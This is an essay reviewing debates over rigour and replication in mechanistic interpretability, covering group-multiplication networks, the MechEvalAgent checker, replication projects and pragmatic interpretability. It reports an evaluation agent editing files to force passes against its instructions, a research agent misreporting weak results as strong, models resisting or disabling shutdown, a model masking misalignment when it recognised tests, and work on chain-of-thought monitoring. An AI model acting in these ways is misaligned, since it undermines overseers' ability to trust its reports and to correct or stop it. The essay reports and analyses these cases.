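Two teams studied small networks that combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. Five cards, for example, have 120 permutations, which form what mathematicians call a group. The network receives two permutations and has to output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other.

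In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the networks use representation theory, which assigns a matrix to each shuffle so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one shuffle after another. They confirmed their account with ablations.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated the setup and reached a different conclusion. It found that neurons sort shuffles into sets called cosets, such as all the shuffles that move the top card to the bottom.

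Suppose the network has to compute whether two shuffles of five cards together move the top card to the bottom. Let p be the position where the first shuffle puts the top card, and q the position from which the second shuffle moves a card to the bottom. The top card reaches the bottom only if p = q. A neuron could test this by assigning the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to positions 1 to 5 and subtracting the value for q from the value for p. If p is 2 and q is 4, the result is 2 − (−2) = 4, so the top card does not reach the bottom. These neurons output zero when the result is negative, so a second neuron subtracts in the opposite order. Both output zero only when p = q. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of starting and final positions, and together their results identify the combined shuffle.

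Stander and colleagues tested this account with causal experiments. Both papers passed peer review at the same conference, a year apart.

### What settled the dispute

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues had missed. In the simplest case, the five cards correspond to five evenly spaced vectors in a four-dimensional space, and the matrix for a shuffle rearranges the vectors just as the shuffle rearranges the cards. Each neuron measures these vectors along one fixed direction, so it can take only five values. Chughtai's team had noticed the matrices, and Stander's team had noticed that the neurons take only a few values.

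Wu and colleagues turned this explanation into a compact proof so that it would be more than a third plausible account. Their program takes a network's weights and an explanation, and calculates an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, works out the lead that network gives each right answer, and calculates an upper bound on how far the real network's scores can differ. If the lead is too large for a difference of that size to overturn, the real network must also be right. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, though it will then be weak.

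Running a network on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles would give its exact accuracy without any explanation of how it works. A good explanation should therefore guarantee an accuracy close to the true one with less computation. Using the new explanation took a third of the time and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues couldn't get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

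The result is good evidence that the new account is more complete, but more than half of the networks lack such a strong guarantee. Someone who favoured an earlier explanation might have found a better way to turn that explanation into a proof.

Lan and colleagues say the first two papers couldn't be compared because their methods differed, and present the case as an argument for standardised audits. But just rerunning the experiments probably wouldn't have settled the dispute, which was mainly about what the measurements meant. A public discussion might have helped the teams agree sooner, but someone would still have had to discover the five vectors.

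### Public reviews, guidelines and records of evidence

Lan and colleagues propose a platform, alongside ordinary peer review, where researchers could post critiques, replications, negative results and unfinished experiments at any time. Much of this material already exists, but it is scattered across forums, chat servers and social media, so someone who reads only the paper would miss it. For example, a researcher commented on a forum that a stricter causal test of the indirect-object circuit had recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference.

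Researchers would also use the platform to propose guidelines, such as always running a method on a random network, and would cite evidence that each guideline catches mistakes. Others could challenge the evidence or suggest changes, and professional auditors could consult the discussion when choosing their own standards.

The third proposal is a system that records which claims depend on which evidence, down to individual plots and assumptions. Suppose a team argues that its SAE is better because it has a higher TPP score on SAEBench. Once Chanin had shown that the score was unreliable, the system would mark the team's claim as doubtful and alert anyone following it. AI agents would help trace these connections and suggest how much confidence each claim deserves, and people would check the results.

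Lan and colleagues cite precedents from other fields. In biology, the MIAME standard lists the minimum information that researchers must report about experiments with microarrays, which measure the activity of many genes at once. In medicine, the GRADE system rates how certain the evidence is. Lan and colleagues give no evidence that either improved research. MIAME looks easier to copy because researchers can agree on what to report before they agree on what counts as strong evidence.

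They insist that guidelines should set only minimal requirements, stay open to revision and never serve as a definitive checklist of correctness. A study could pass every item and still be wrong. However, some of their example guidelines are quite demanding. One would require every confirmed claim to pass three tests on unfamiliar data, including a test of whether the circuit has unnecessary parts. The indirect-object circuit would probably fail that test, as it failed Shi and colleagues' minimality test.

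An invented medical case in the paper shows what an audit could add to a rerun. A study claims to have found the components that a model uses to flag possible heart attacks, and the auditors reproduce its main plots. But the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors compare the scores for "urgent" and "not urgent", they find that several of the components have almost no effect or the opposite effect, so they reject the claim.

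The platform has no users yet, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it can't work without them.

### Running the code as well as reading the report

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, an AI system for checking interpretability projects. It is based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and examines a project's code and data as well as its report. One agent checks whether the conclusions match the results. Another repeats the experiments without seeing the report, and a third compares the new results with the originals. The system also tests whether the findings extend to another model or new data.

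The team tried it on 30 projects. Ten were AI agents' replications of known results, ten were agents' attempts at open-ended questions, and ten were code repositories from published human research.

One agent that tried to replicate the indirect-object circuit wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Its own code showed that the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance, so on average the circuit slightly favoured the wrong name. In another project, an agent reported a correlation of 0.66, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The original agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so.

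Over 90% of the 30 projects had at least one reproducibility failure, but this doesn't mean that 90% of the findings were wrong or impossible to reproduce. The checks also covered repetitive code and code that didn't help achieve the project's goal. Each block of code was checked for errors too, even though agents often fixed an early error in a later block.

The scoring rule was also strict, because the system evaluated every project three times and a project failed a check if it failed in any one run. Suppose a flawless project faces ten reproducibility checks, and each run has a 2% chance of wrongly failing each check. If these errors are independent, the project has about a 45% chance (1 − 0.98³⁰) of failing at least one check.

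The human repositories did slightly better overall than the agents' projects, and much better at reporting uncertainty:

| | Human repositories | Agent replications | Open-ended agent projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks passed | 78.9% | 75.0% | 75.7% |
| Projects that adequately reported uncertainty or significance | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Agreement with human judges | 80.5% | 86.4% | 80.5% |
| Average time for a human to evaluate one project | 3.35 hours | 1.0 hour | 2.3 hours |

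Bai and colleagues don't say how many of the human repositories had a reproducibility failure, so the figure of over 90% shouldn't be applied to published research. The 60% comes from only ten repositories, and another sample could easily have given a different figure. Some of the problems were clearly real, though. One repository lacked the code for two sets of experiments reported in the paper, and another contained a notebook file that wouldn't open.

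Three of the paper's authors served as the human judges. They found 87 failures, and MechEvalAgent caught 67 of them. It also reported 51 that the judges had missed, though that number is unclear because averages in an appendix add up to about 137 across the 30 projects. The judges rated the system's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but they were rating their own system, and each project had only one judge.

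The agreement rates of over 80% are less impressive than they look. If each reported problem is one failed check, MechEvalAgent disagreed with the judges 71 times, because it missed 20 failures they found and reported 51 they did not. A program that passed every check would have disagreed 87 times. The system's value therefore depends on whether the 51 extra problems are real, which independent reviewers could check.

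When the researchers stopped the system from running code, or gave it only the report, agreement fell to about 45% on average. These restricted versions gave too many projects failing marks, partly because they had to judge whether results were reproducible without trying to reproduce them. The comparison doesn't measure how well human reviewers do with the paper alone.

The checker also needs supervision. In early trials it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers then restricted its access to the files and tracked any changes.

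### Rewriting the experiments

In *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, the founder of Second Look Research proposes checking AI safety papers differently, by implementing each one from scratch, exactly as written, and comparing the results. This can catch mistakes that rerunning the original code would miss. If the original code accidentally swaps two labels, rerunning it gives the same wrong answer, but a new program probably won't contain the same mistake.

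After this first stage, the team looks for weaknesses such as poor baselines, results that hold for only one family of models, and limitations that are visible in the code but missing from the paper. If a replication fails, the team asks the original researchers for advice, since the team may have made the mistake. If they still disagree, the team publishes the original researchers' response.

The founder warns that people who set out to find bad papers will judge papers to be bad even when they aren't, and expects most replications to work with at most two very minor problems. The team chooses papers partly by how unlikely they seem to replicate. This is a sensible use of a small budget, but the team's failure rate won't show how often AI safety papers fail in general.

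Second Look Research held its first summer fellowship in 2026. It reports that the results of Google's experiments on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, still hold for GPT-5.5, a newer and more capable model. It also thinks it is worth continuing to test whether models can use meaningless filler text to do hidden reasoning. Once it has working code for a paper, it expects testing a new model to cost up to $5,000, and sometimes nothing. It plans to try running these tests with one part-time undergraduate. In its experience, writing up the results can take longer than the programming.

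These experiments are relevant to AI safety, but they study what models write and how well they answer, so they provide little evidence about whether published circuits or SAE features would hold up if checked the same way.

### Who would pay for the checking?

A successful replication helps everyone who builds on the original finding, but the person who does it rarely gets a publication that counts for much. A researcher on the study of six choices in measuring faithfulness has said that reimplementing other people's experiments takes a lot of time and often brings little reward. The effort was worthwhile in that case mostly because the researcher was also building a software library.

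Lan and colleagues hope that public profiles will reward reviewers by showing their critiques and replications, much as GitHub profiles show programmers' work. But these records are a reward only if employers and universities take them seriously, which a platform can't guarantee.

The founder of Second Look Research doubts that volunteers or bounties would be enough, because even a minimal replication can cost thousands of dollars in computing. The organization plans to pay fellows at first and full-time staff later. Paying people makes the work depend on grants, but lets them spend weeks checking a result that may turn out to be correct and unremarkable.

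One commenter on the proposal suggested that AI companies already replicate the important findings, since they have to test any technique they adopt. The founder doubted this, and replied that outside researchers wouldn't benefit anyway if the companies kept the results private. Companies also have little reason to test an explanation they don't plan to use.

Another commenter asked for an example of a safety paper that people had trusted for too long, where an early replication would have saved effort. The founder named a paper on adversarial training by the research organisation Redwood Research, whose authors later admitted that parts of it had been misleading. This shows that influential papers can mislead readers, but it is weaker evidence of how much a separate team would have helped, because the authors corrected the paper themselves.

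### Do AI agents make checking cheaper?

MechEvalAgent was faster than the human judges, typically taking less than half an hour to evaluate an agent's project and about an hour for a human-written repository. But AI agents are also making new claims easier to produce.

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) describes a system that proposes explanations of how models work, and designs and runs experiments. The system draws on a database of 13,000 studies and a library of 32 methods. In tests on 16 existing papers, it reproduced experiments more reliably than Claude Code or an earlier AI research system. It could therefore help people check published findings as well as produce new ones.

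In one case study, Mechanist reported an attention head that helps a small model keep track of what other people believe. Setting the head's output to zero reduced accuracy on questions about those beliefs from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on corresponding questions about facts stayed at 71%. A researcher could repeat this ablation with little effort, but finding out whether the head tracks beliefs or responds to something simpler in the wording of the questions would take more work.

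*candid thoughts on ReplicationBench*, a personal reflection on having AI agents replicate astrophysics papers, argues that the difficulty of doing research used to keep out many bad papers. It warns that agents could produce large numbers of papers that look sound but contain subtle errors. The writer could tell when an agent had skipped a step or used a fallback answer, but admits missing many other errors.

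Mechanist has its own verification agent, which checks the data and metrics and tests whether a supported conclusion holds with other methods, datasets or models. In the case studies, this agent used the same underlying model as the agents that proposed the hypotheses and ran the experiments, so it may have missed the same errors. When work failed verification, a different model, GPT-5.4, also reviewed it. The system then revised the hypothesis or the experiment and tried again until the result passed or the budget ran out. Each attempt is another chance to pass by luck, so an outside reviewer would need to see the failed versions as well as the final one.

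## Why do some researchers resist these reforms?

Some researchers think interpretability is too young a field to have settled what a good explanation looks like, which auditors need to know before they can check one. Others care more about whether an explanation is useful in practice than whether it passes a test.

### Discovering cells before counting them

Olah and Jermyn argue in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* that young sciences are often qualitative and become quantitative as they mature. The discovery of cells was a qualitative result that led only many decades later to quantitative tools, such as counting white blood cells in cancer research. On this view, a benchmark for circuits or SAE features is premature if nobody knows whether these are the right things to measure, because it could reward researchers for measuring the wrong things more precisely.

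Their second example is spectral lines, the narrow bands of colour that identify chemical elements. Olah and Jermyn say that this discovery only really became quantitative when Niels Bohr connected the lines to the orbits of electrons. The history suggests that it was quantitative earlier. Physicists had already measured hydrogen's lines precisely, and Johann Balmer published a formula for their wavelengths in 1885, 28 years before Bohr's model explained it. These measurements gave Bohr precise results to explain, even though nobody had known what caused the lines when they were made.

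The complaint about invented metrics is harder to answer. *Reflections on Qualitative Research* describes papers that define a metric, claim it corresponds to some interesting property, and then measure it very rigorously. The paper calls this "a kind of Cargo-Cult Science", borrowing the physicist Richard Feynman's term for research that imitates the outward forms of science.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has described a similar problem in its own work. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team spent months improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations. The scores improved, but the team didn't know what an imperfect score meant, or how small the error had to be before an SAE would be useful. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says, "I honestly don't think I learned that much in the first half of 2024." Pre-registration or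 a significance test wouldn't have helped, because nobody doubted that the scores had improved.

Defenders of qualitative work also think careful observation can be strong evidence. In an interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah says researchers can "really objectively understand" very small pieces of a network by working with them. He also reports that the same features and circuits form in networks with different training data and architectures, much as different animals have similar anatomies. A forum post about *Zoom In*, an early essay on circuits from Olah's team at OpenAI, says claims about circuits are "very much falsifiable", because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights change, but it also says these claims cover much less than the model's overall behaviour.

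This is a good defence of observation that leads to predictions. Finding the same feature in many networks is weaker evidence on its own. Heap and colleagues found features with plausible explanations in networks with random weights, so a feature might recur because it comes from the text the networks all process.

### Pointing the telescope at the sky

At a NeurIPS workshop, Bau (2025, *In Defense of Curiosity*) replied to the DeepMind team with a story about the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice. By 1600 they were making spectacles, which Bau calls pragmatic glassmaking. Galileo ground Murano glass into telescope lenses and raised the magnification from threefold to twentyfold. He showed the Venetian senators ships fifty miles away, and they doubled his salary. He had no practical reason to point the telescope at the sky, but he did, and he saw the moons of Jupiter.

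Bau runs an interpretability lab and divides its research into three kinds. The first is adversarial, such as detecting when a model's answer differs from what it internally represents as true. The second, which Bau considers the most important, aims to help people learn from AI. The third is scientific. AI gives researchers a second example of intelligence that they can take apart, and Bau wants them to use it to study what thinking, belief and meaning are, even without a practical reason.

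A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, because he had long been working on the big scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and revised the essay, adding that he didn't mean to recommend "idle random musings". His revised argument is closer to that of the DeepMind team, who also want curious researchers to start somewhere promising. Bau and the team still differ mainly on whether the starting point has to matter for AI safety.

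Bau's argument is about which questions to ask. It gives no reason to avoid testing the answers. Galileo's observations of Saturn show why testing matters. Bau lists Saturn's rings among the things Galileo saw, but Galileo mistook them for two smaller bodies on either side of the planet. Christiaan Huygens worked out in the 1650s that Galileo had seen a ring.

### Has the time for standards come?

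Olah and Jermyn expect fields to become quantitative eventually, so their argument is partly about timing. Lan and colleagues, who want public reviews and shared guidelines, accept that a free-form start was good for the field. They think researchers now have enough experience to begin setting standards, and that guidelines open to revision won't lock in assumptions too early.

They don't say how to tell when there is enough experience. In the same passage, they write that what counts as good experimental practice is still unclear, so exploration should remain the norm. The two statements are compatible if the first guidelines cover only basic mistakes, such as failing to run a method on a random network, but are harder to reconcile if the guidelines define a successful explanation.

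*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a forum post from the same week as the DeepMind team's, makes a different argument about timing. It defends the goal of fully understanding networks, which the DeepMind team had stopped pursuing, and also calls for more rigour. One strict test uses causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that the explanation treats as interchangeable, to check whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. According to the post, every existing technique gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strictest tests the writer could devise.

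A test that every method fails can't show which method is better. The post therefore recommends starting with weaker tests and gradually moving to stricter ones. It also argues that researchers have little incentive to use harder tests, because a circuit that passes one may look no more impressive than earlier circuits, and few people want to write a paper about it. It proposes that the field give such papers more credit.

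This position suits the indirect-object circuit fairly well, since it failed Shi and colleagues' strict tests but is still a useful partial description.

### The pragmatic alternative

The DeepMind team's main objection is that a true and well-tested finding may not matter. In its post, the team asks researchers to choose a "North Star", a goal that would help make advanced AI safe if achieved, and to measure progress towards it with a proxy task on today's models.

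Its leading example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. Anthropic's existing tests found misaligned behaviour 0% of the time, but the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. The researchers took the difference between its activations on contrasting prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing a real user. When they subtracted this difference while the model was running, misaligned behaviour reappeared about 8% of the time. They only partly understood the model's internals, and SAEs had done no better than this much simpler method.

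In another case, the DeepMind team investigated a model's behaviour without analysing its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a simulated computer terminal and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

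The team says it no longer believes that methods which look inside a model are inherently more rigorous. The shutdown study supports this change of mind, because the new prompt gave the explanation a test it could have failed. The explanation may not hold for other models, because the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

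The plan still leaves room for research driven by curiosity. The team advises researchers to explore freely for a fixed period (its own target is two weeks), then look for a task that tests whether they have found something real. They may choose the task after seeing their results. If they can't find one, they may extend the period once, but should otherwise move on. The task shouldn't depend entirely on interpretability concepts. For example, showing that a vector made from prompts about testing increases blackmail is better evidence than showing that a feature has some causal effect and appears to represent testing.

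The team is wary of projects on toy models and small language models such as GPT-2 small, and holds them to a higher standard of relevance, because the models' quirks may not carry over to frontier models. All the circuits that Shi and colleagues tested came from models this small, so this standard would count against the most careful statistical work on circuits.

One reader of the post objected that theories of change are a poor guide to the biggest discoveries. The reader's examples were Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. The team replies that this might be true and that some of the field should do undirected research, though its members disagree about how much. They argue that the next researcher to choose a project should probably choose a pragmatic one, because many researchers already prefer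 basic science for its own sake. They admit that they find it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering is overcrowded.

In a companion post, a Google DeepMind team says that interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights but weak at being complete or precise. The team therefore looks for uses that don't need a high-confidence explanation of the whole model. One of those uses is investigating serious misbehaviour, such as a model adding a security flaw to the code that monitors it. Investigators would have to find out whether the model was scheming or confused, and the team says that sounding the alarm would take "strong and rigorous evidence". The investigators could ignore most of the network, but their account of the incident would still need the kind of support that the reformers ask for.

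### Judging papers by what people can do with them

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, an ICML 2026 position paper by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, proposes a broader version of the pragmatic standard. It calls research actionable if its insights guide decisions that people wouldn't otherwise have made and that serve a goal outside interpretability. The goal could be safety, but it could also be improving performance or helping a doctor judge when to trust a diagnosis.

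They grade research on concreteness, which is how precisely it specifies an action, and validation, which is how much evidence shows that the action works. They rate Wang and colleagues' indirect-object study low on both because it neither recommended nor tested a practical use, but they call such exploratory work "imperative to drive the field forward". A study that extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters ranks high on both.

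The tests depend on the kind of action:

| What the research is meant to change | What researchers should show |
|---|---|
| A model's output | It beats prompting or fine-tuning, identifies the right components, works in other settings and leaves unrelated behaviour alone |
| How people use a model | People do their task better, understand the explanation and get a stable one when they repeat the analysis |
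| Policy | Regulators or safety teams can do something new, or do it at lower cost |

Much of this overlaps with the reformers' demands for baselines, causal tests and repeated analyses, but Orgad and colleagues start from the decision an explanation is supposed to improve. They criticise researchers for "grading on a curve", which means comparing interpretability methods only with each other.

Even researchers who set out to do practical work find it difficult. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who flagged them as not actionable enough. Orgad and colleagues blame incentives, because researchers can publish a new method without applying it and reviewers may dismiss an application as "merely engineering".

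They say they don't disagree with Bau. They want actionability to be a core criterion for judging research, but they accept that some valuable research won't meet it soon, or perhaps at all. This gives reviewers little guidance on an exploratory paper that scores low on both scales, which could prove as valuable as the indirect-object study or lead nowhere.

Orgad and colleagues' definition is hard to apply, as one of their examples shows. They say the discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns, directly influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. Under their definition, the example counts only if Mamba's designers would have made different choices without the discovery. Nobody can rerun the design process to check, so the evidence has to come from the designers' account of their reasoning.

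### Can a useful method still mislead?

The latest revision of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical demands, but not claims of usefulness. It argues that a test of usefulness can still mislead if it has no null model or estimate of uncertainty. An earlier version didn't exempt exploratory work, and compared a claim without an estimate of uncertainty to a clinical trial without confidence intervals.

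Evaluation awareness illustrates the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 8 of 100 test conversations (95% confidence interval about 4% to 15%) after researchers subtract a vector meant to represent being tested, and in 6 of 100 after they subtract a random vector of the same length. The comparison would suggest that almost any disturbance of this size has a similar effect, even though the first result alone would look like a success.

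A random vector wouldn't rule out every other explanation. The DeepMind team points out that a vector for evaluation awareness might also contain concepts related to misalignment, so subtracting it could cause bad behaviour that the model would never have shown in real use. The team doesn't think this happened with Sonnet 4.5 but thinks the possibility is important to check. The team also notes that several vectors completely stopped the model from saying it was being tested, yet didn't lead to blackmail. Reporting only one vector would hide how much the result depends on which vector is used.

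*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is otherwise close to pragmatism. It treats explanations as models that help people predict and control a system, and rejects the idea that each network has a single correct explanation. It argues that researchers are free to choose what they want an explanation for, but that finding the best one is then an objective problem of inference. A pragmatist can accept this, because it applies equally to claims that a steering vector works and to claims about a circuit.

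### The fear that scores will replace understanding

In a personal essay, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh imagines two scoreboards. One records whether researchers learned something real about how a model works, and the other records whether a method improved a chosen measure, such as how well it detects deception. Pragmatic interpretability is supposed to use both, but Yogesh fears the second will take over because an improved number is easier to recognise as progress.

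Researchers who study a model's internals are also at a disadvantage, because they are judged against simple methods, such as prompting, that don't require this extra work. Research that improves understanding without beating those methods may then lose support. Yogesh would rather researchers commit to either understanding the machine or improving the measure, and be honest about which they are doing.

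The essay's example is natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic announced in May 2026. This method trains a language model to describe another model's activations in words. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a description, and that the describing model could infer things the activation doesn't contain. It might report that a model was thinking about being tested when the activation contained no such thought. Yogesh concludes that the method fails to provide understanding and might also fail as a safety tool. The first conclusion is reasonable if understanding means tracing a mechanism. Yogesh supports the second by describing a possible failure, but doesn't measure how often it happens.

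The DeepMind team partly answers this objection by letting researchers aim for understanding. The proxy task can then be a prediction that follows from their explanation, and beating other methods matters less. In one project, researchers suspected that training a model to reason mostly teaches it when to use skills it already has, such as going back to correct a mistake. They had the base model, the version from before the reasoning training, write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. This tested their idea about training without requiring them to show that the combination was the best way to solve problems.

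But the same post says that most contributions to safety come from learning which methods work, since findings about today's models may not apply to future ones. The team values one of its own discoveries about hallucination mainly as evidence that SAEs are good for exploration. This is close to what Yogesh fears, because the team is using a finding about a model to support a tool.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) addresses doubts about whether the field is worthwhile at all. Some skeptics think neural networks are too complex to understand. Potts replies that people built them and can examine every part, while biologists study systems nobody designed and are not discouraged. Others think engineers don't need theories, and he responds that structural engineers would never claim they don't need models of the wind.

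He also rejects the claim that interpretability has never improved a model. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a method for explaining image classifiers to find a better classifier, and he says research on induction heads helped researchers design alternatives to the transformer, including H3 and BASED. But he counts informal analysis of how networks behave as interpretability. If nearly any study of a network qualifies, interpretability has obviously been useful, but that is little evidence about whether circuits or SAEs have been.

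Potts is most critical about safety. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter and agree with its users excessively. People noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's later training and standing instructions. As far as Potts knew, nobody had used a circuit to find or correct the problem, and he had no safety success to cite. The Sonnet 4.5 audit, which the DeepMind team described four months later, comes closer to being one. It also relied on behavioural tests, but interpretability researchers made those tests informative again.

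Potts largely wants the field to remain "creative, chaotic". He also wants deeper theory, studies of phenomena that people care about, more improvements to real models and less focus on AI safety. These requests would partly please both camps, but he doesn't say how a researcher with limited time should choose among them.

### When does exploration end?

Researchers in this debate disagree about when exploration should stop and who should decide, though none of them rejects testing altogether. Lan and colleagues want the community to develop common standards. The DeepMind team leaves the decision to the researchers themselves, but says they should set a date in advance and ideally discuss their progress with someone outside the project.

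Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which carried out the Sonnet 4.5 audit, works more loosely. According to the DeepMind post, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a final result but not much help before then. One project he supervised began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot normally plays. The researchers explored for a month or two without a clear goal before noticing a direction in the model's activations that seemed to correspond to this character. They then asked whether keeping the activations high along that direction would make the model harder to jailbreak without making it less capable.

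The DeepMind team thinks this project might have made no progress if the researchers had started by looking for a task. It attributes the project's success to the researchers' good judgement and early access to new models, and warns that most readers have neither. But readers can't check a researcher's judgement, whereas they can check which claims the researcher decided on before the final experiment if the paper reports them.

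Labelling exploratory work matters because researchers may choose a proxy task after seeing their results. Trying ten tasks and reporting only the one that worked creates the same problem as running sixty analyses and publishing one. The exemption for exploratory work in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also depends on readers knowing which work is exploratory.

One exploratory finding that passed a later test came from the DeepMind team, which was using SAEs to study why models make things up. The researchers unexpectedly found features that seemed to show whether a model could recall facts about a person or thing. To test this, they changed the features' activity, and could make the model invent facts where it would have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" in reply to simple questions.

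The team concedes that there are many ways to find a vector that interferes with such answers, but this result impressed them because the search that found the features made no reference to refusing to answer. Makelov and colleagues optimised directly for a direction that would change the model's answer, and would have found one even in a layer with random weights. The steering experiment is therefore a more severe test, although it doesn't show that the model relies on these features whenever it decides whether to answer. The researchers could repeat the steering with randomly chosen features to find out how often such a search succeeds by luck.

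The DeepMind team also used the same technique to predict that SAE classifiers would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this prediction mostly failed. The team's post mentions one exception, a study in which SAEs seemed better for detecting personal information, though they did worse when all the data were in English.

The two results show why a deadline has to apply to a particular claim. If the team had judged SAEs as a whole after two weeks, it could have abandoned the tool that later found the entity features, or kept believing that SAE classifiers would be more reliable. The prediction about classifiers could fail even if the team was right that a feature responds to a recognisable concept. A paper could have reported that observation as exploratory and the prediction as not yet tested.

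## Has published practice changed?

No study appears to have compared how often mechanistic interpretability papers followed practices such as labeling exploratory claims before and after the proposals. A reader can check a single paper for such a label, but measuring a change would require comparable samples of papers from both periods. The same rules would have to be applied to both samples, for example about what counts as a null model.

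Surveys can show whether published practice has changed only if they use the same rules. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found that 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%, included a study with people. Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11% of the 617 conference papers they surveyed. Much of this fifteenfold difference probably comes from how each team chose its papers, so it doesn't show that user studies became more common.

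Choosing comparable papers is also hard. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a search for "mechanistic interpretability" returns many papers that have nothing to do with neural networks, but adding "neural networks" excludes relevant ones. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on the topic at three venues in 2025, after 3.7-fold growth. This growth brings in many newcomers, so average practice could change even if no individual researcher did anything differently.

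Small samples would detect only the largest changes. If the share of papers with a null model doubled from 20% to 40%, a sample of 30 papers from each period would give a 95% confidence interval for the rise of about −3 to 43 percentage points, which includes zero. With 100 papers from each period, the interval would be about 8 to 32 points.

### The closest existing counts

Moshkovitz and colleagues come closest, because they asked a language model the same 20 questions about papers from different years. They present the results as a snapshot, but their figures for each conference can be compared across two consecutive years:

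| What the paper claims to do | NeurIPS, 2023 → 2024 | ICML, 2023 → 2024 | ICLR, 2024 → 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test faithfulness | 49% → 52% | 58% → 53% | 63% → 61% |
| Compare with existing methods | 74% → 69% | 82% → 74% | 70% → 77% |
| Propose a new evaluation metric | 19% → 16% | 13% → 15% | 16% → 24% |
| Formally define explainability | 7% → 7% | 16% → 10% | 14% → 11% |
| Include a user study | 11% → 11% | 11% → 9% | 11% → 11% |

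None of these figures rises at all three conferences. Some of the changes are probably noise. Judging from the fractions, ICML 2023 supplied only about 38 papers, so a single paper moves its figures by 2.6 percentage points.

The table can't show whether the proposals worked, because it ends with the ICLR 2025 papers, which authors submitted in autumn 2024, before most of the proposals appeared. It also covers explainability in general, and only about 19% of the papers were mainly about mechanistic interpretability. The language model recorded what authors claimed, so a weak test of faithfulness counted as much as a strong one. But the figures would make a useful baseline if somebody asked the same questions about papers from 2026 and added some about null models and repeated analyses.

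For *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to examine 56,800 papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, the share of empirical papers that provided code and used open datasets rose from 11% to 64%.

Studies of AI research that don't separate out interpretability still matter for anyone studying interpretability alone. If interpretability researchers release more code in 2026 than in 2023, they may just be following the rest of AI research. A good study would therefore count the same practices in other machine learning papers from those years.

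Coakley and colleagues had also hoped to record whether a paper states a hypothesis and whether it makes a prediction, which are closer to what the reformers want. They dropped both variables because too few of their 400 hand-coded papers had one of the two answers, yes or no, to test the language model reliably. Practices that are rare or nearly universal are hard to count automatically, and pre-registration would have the same problem.

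### Lin and Liu's audits

Lin and Liu, who want papers to disclose their identification assumptions, audited mechanistic interpretability directly. One coder examined ten papers, including Wang and colleagues' study of the indirect-object circuit and two of Anthropic's best-known papers on SAEs:

| What the coder looked for | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement of identification assumptions, with "yes" reserved for a dedicated section | 0 | 6 | 4 |
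| A falsifiability test, with "partly" meaning only a sensitivity analysis | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| A validation metric offered as causal support | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Eight abstracts implied a causal claim without stating it outright. The other two made an explicit claim but didn't name an identification strategy.

Some of these codes are debatable. Wang and colleagues got a "no" for falsifiability, but their completeness test makes "partly" a fairer code. Lin and Liu also write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 attention heads, but the circuit has 26.

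Lin and Liu chose the ten papers to cover four types of method, and say the results don't estimate how common a practice is. The papers date from 2023 and 2024, so they can't show a response to proposals from 2025 and 2026.

In a second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers. Neither found a section on identification assumptions in any of them. By their judgments, 19 papers offered a validation metric as causal support when taking the more lenient code in each disagreement, and 26 did when taking the harsher one.

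The coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. The finding that 0 out of 30 papers had a section on assumptions is therefore almost meaningless, because an abstract would hardly ever mention such a section. Lin and Liu treat this finding as their most robust because every coder reproduced it, but coders who read only abstracts would probably agree on it whatever the papers contained.

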